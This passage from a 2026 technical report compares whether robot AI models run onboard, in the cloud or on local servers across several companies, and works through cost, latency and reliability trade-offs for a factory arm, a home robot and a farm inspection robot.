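Companies disagree most about action generation. Figure said in 2025 that its first Helix model was the first VLA to run entirely on low-power GPUs inside the robot and was ready for commercial deployment. Chiam and colleagues report that Figure still runs Helix onboard. The four-minute dishwasher run with Helix 02 was a company demonstration, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often the robot would succeed in a customer's kitchen.

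Physical Intelligence, by contrast, runs its π0.7 model on a single H100 outside the robot, according to Chiam and colleagues. In October 2026 the company opened a test version of a service that lets robot builders upload demonstrations, adapt its latest models and run them in the cloud. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents about twenty early applications. In one, a wheel loader in Utah scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody inside the loader. In another, a two-armed robot smooths the edges of parts for more robots like itself. Its makers had first spent four days improving the model through the service.

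Most of these applications, in places as far apart as Japan, Switzerland and the United States, used cloud inference. This is the best evidence so far that a cloud model can generate actions for robots outside a laboratory. But Physical Intelligence sells the service and chose the examples, and it reports that some of the deployments had network connection problems.

Dream Labs, a newer company, offers a WAM in the same way. Its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces Dream-1, which customers can connect to a two-armed robot through a public cloud service, with prices starting at $3 per hour. The company says the model works on robots that were not in its training data, without further training.

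Nvidia's DreamZero needs two GB200 GPUs to run at a useful speed, while the lighter Turbo version of its GR00T 2 runs on a humanoid's onboard Thor computer. DreamZero is still mainly a research model. The robotics company Telexistence tried it on retail tasks to see whether it could outperform the VLAs already in production, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which took part in the trial.

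Google DeepMind also offers both kinds of model. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, follows the progress of a task and coordinates several robots. Developers use it through Google's cloud (iClarified, *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration*, 2026). Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 generates actions on the robot itself. A developer who combined the two would have roughly the arrangement in the first table.

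| Company and model | Where it runs | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix | On the robot | Company demonstrations, with commercial use as the aim |
| Sunday, Memo's model | On the robot since July, previously in the cloud | Company tests in unfamiliar rooms |
| Physical Intelligence, latest models | In the cloud | Test version of a service, with some commercial jobs |
| Dream Labs, Dream-1 | In the cloud | Public service |
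| Nvidia, DreamZero | On two data-centre GPUs | Research and customer trials |
| Nvidia, GR00T 2 Turbo | On the robot | Model for robot builders |
| Google DeepMind, ER 2 | In the cloud | Service for developers |
| Google DeepMind, On-Device 2 | On the robot | Model for robot builders |

Tesla and 1X add little evidence. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk now aims to deliver Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to customers in late 2027 and blames the delay on problems with its hands, durability and AI. Whatever design Tesla chooses, customers have not used it yet. Early buyers of 1X's NEO agree that the company's employees may steer it remotely, and the robot needs a connection while they do, even if its AI models run onboard.

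The choices closely follow the companies' business models. Figure and Sunday build their own robots, so they can design the model and the computer together. Physical Intelligence and Dream Labs sell models for other companies' robots, which carry all kinds of computers. A cloud service works with any of these computers, keeps the model's weights private and lets the seller replace the model at any time. A company's decision to use the cloud is therefore only weak evidence that the cloud is technically better for the robot.

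Forecasts differ too. Chiam and colleagues expect the biggest model builders to favour the cloud for heavy reasoning. In *Three-tier humanoid robot architecture shift opens edge AI opportunities*, Liao (2026) reports that computing for humanoids is moving from the cloud towards the robot, with some of it even in the hands and feet. Both can be right if planning models grow in data centres while action models move onto the robot.

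### A fixed arm on a wired factory line

Suppose 20 arms pick parts from a belt moving at 20 centimetres per second. The arms are bolted to the floor and have mains power, so battery life doesn't matter, and a network cable avoids the jitter of Wi-Fi.

VLA-Perf gives a response time of 3.8 milliseconds for a B100 in the same building, during which the belt moves less than a millimetre. The belt moves about half a centimetre while a nearby cloud server responds over a wired connection, and about one centimetre while an onboard Thor computes. By these idealised figures, even the cloud server is faster than the onboard computer.

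Reliability is the better reason to keep the server in the building. If a stopped line costs $10,000 an hour and the internet connection fails for two hours a year, those outages cost a company that relies on cloud inference $20,000 a year. The company could instead buy two computers, each with an RTX 6000 Pro card, for a total of about $50,000, less than half the price of 20 Thor kits. If one computer fails, the other can keep nearly the whole line running, since one card served 18 robots in the Robion test.

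An edge server with a backup will generate actions, and each arm's own controller will continue to handle motor control and the protective stop. Splitting the model between server and arm would make no sense here, because running all of it on the server is about twelve times faster.

Several things would change this decision:

- With only one or two arms, a PC beside each is simpler than a shared server.
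- If the parts always arrive in the same position, the line may not need a large AI model at all. Factories have used hand-written control programs for decades.
- A company with one arm at each of 50 small sites might prefer to rent a cloud model, as long as the parts lie still and the line can tolerate a pause.

### A home robot on ordinary Wi-Fi

The second robot folds laundry and clears tables for one hour a day, and its maker wants to sell it for about $20,000. The objects it handles mostly lie still, so delay alone wouldn't rule out the cloud. It would use the household's own network, which also carries other people's video calls and may have a dead spot in the laundry room.

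The cloud and onboard versions cost almost the same. Over five years the robot works about 1,825 hours, which would cost $5,475 in the cloud at Dream Labs' lowest price of $3 per hour. A Thor kit costs $5,499. The cloud version is slightly more expensive because it also needs a small onboard computer, at $399 for an Orin Nano kit. However, the maker pays for the Thor before it sells the robot, while it can pass on the cloud charge month by month.

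The costs are so close that the choice depends on reliability and privacy, and both favour the robot's own computer. Sunday has already moved its model onboard because of network jitter. An onboard model also lets the images used to generate actions stay in the home.

The maker should therefore run action generation, obstacle avoidance and anything more urgent on the robot. Planning and conversation can use the cloud, with a small onboard model that can finish the current job if the connection drops. The robot can build its map onboard while it charges, when it has time and mains power.

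A cheaper robot would reverse the decision. Dream Labs notes that a pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000, so a Thor would cost almost three times as much as the arms. An owner who uses them for 100 hours a year would pay $300 a year for the cloud model. Arms on a table can also usually stop safely if the Wi-Fi fails.

If bigger action models performed much better, that would also favour running them on a server. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a robot can run them, and Carr calculates that it rose only 10.7-fold between Nvidia's Jetson TX1 of 2015 and the present Thor, while compute speed rose 2,070-fold. Bandwidth therefore doubled about every three years. In VLA-Perf, Thor can run a 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 only 2.1 times a second. If bandwidth kept growing at the same rate, it would be about seven years before a Jetson board could run the model ten times a second,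 though smaller number formats could shorten the wait.

Such a household might do better with its own server than with a distant one. A PC with a good graphics card could run the larger model over the home Wi-Fi and keep the video inside the house. The owner would have to buy and maintain the PC, and the laundry room would still be a Wi-Fi dead spot.

### A field robot with poor coverage

The third robot inspects fences and water troughs on a farm and has a mobile signal for perhaps half of its route. It moves slowly and is often more than a kilometre from the nearest person.

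If the robot stops in a dead zone to wait for a server, someone has to drive out and fetch it. So it needs to carry everything required to finish its round and return, including a local map and a planner that can handle a fallen branch or a closed gate. The planner can be a small model that leaves hard problems for later, since most of them will still be there the next day.

The cloud remains useful for work without a deadline. The robot can store its pictures and upload them when the signal returns. The 2.7 GB of small images from an eight-hour shift would take about 19 minutes to upload over VLA-Perf's 4G connection. A large model can then look for damage in the pictures and prepare the next day's route.

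With better coverage, planning would be the first computation to move off the robot. A farm with its own 5G network could run the planner on a server in the barn, though the robot would still need a way to get home if that network failed. A satellite link could reach most of the route, but trees can block the signal, and the terminal can draw tens of watts, about as much as the computer it would replace.

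How much computing a robot can carry also depends on its size. A wheel loader has an engine that produces more than 100 kilowatts, so a desktop GPU that draws half a kilowatt would barely change its fuel use. Its builder could put a small server in the cab, given enough cooling and protection from dust and vibration. An inspection robot with a battery as small as the TurtleBot's could not power a Thor for even half an hour. It has to use much smaller models or stay close to a vehicle that carries the server.
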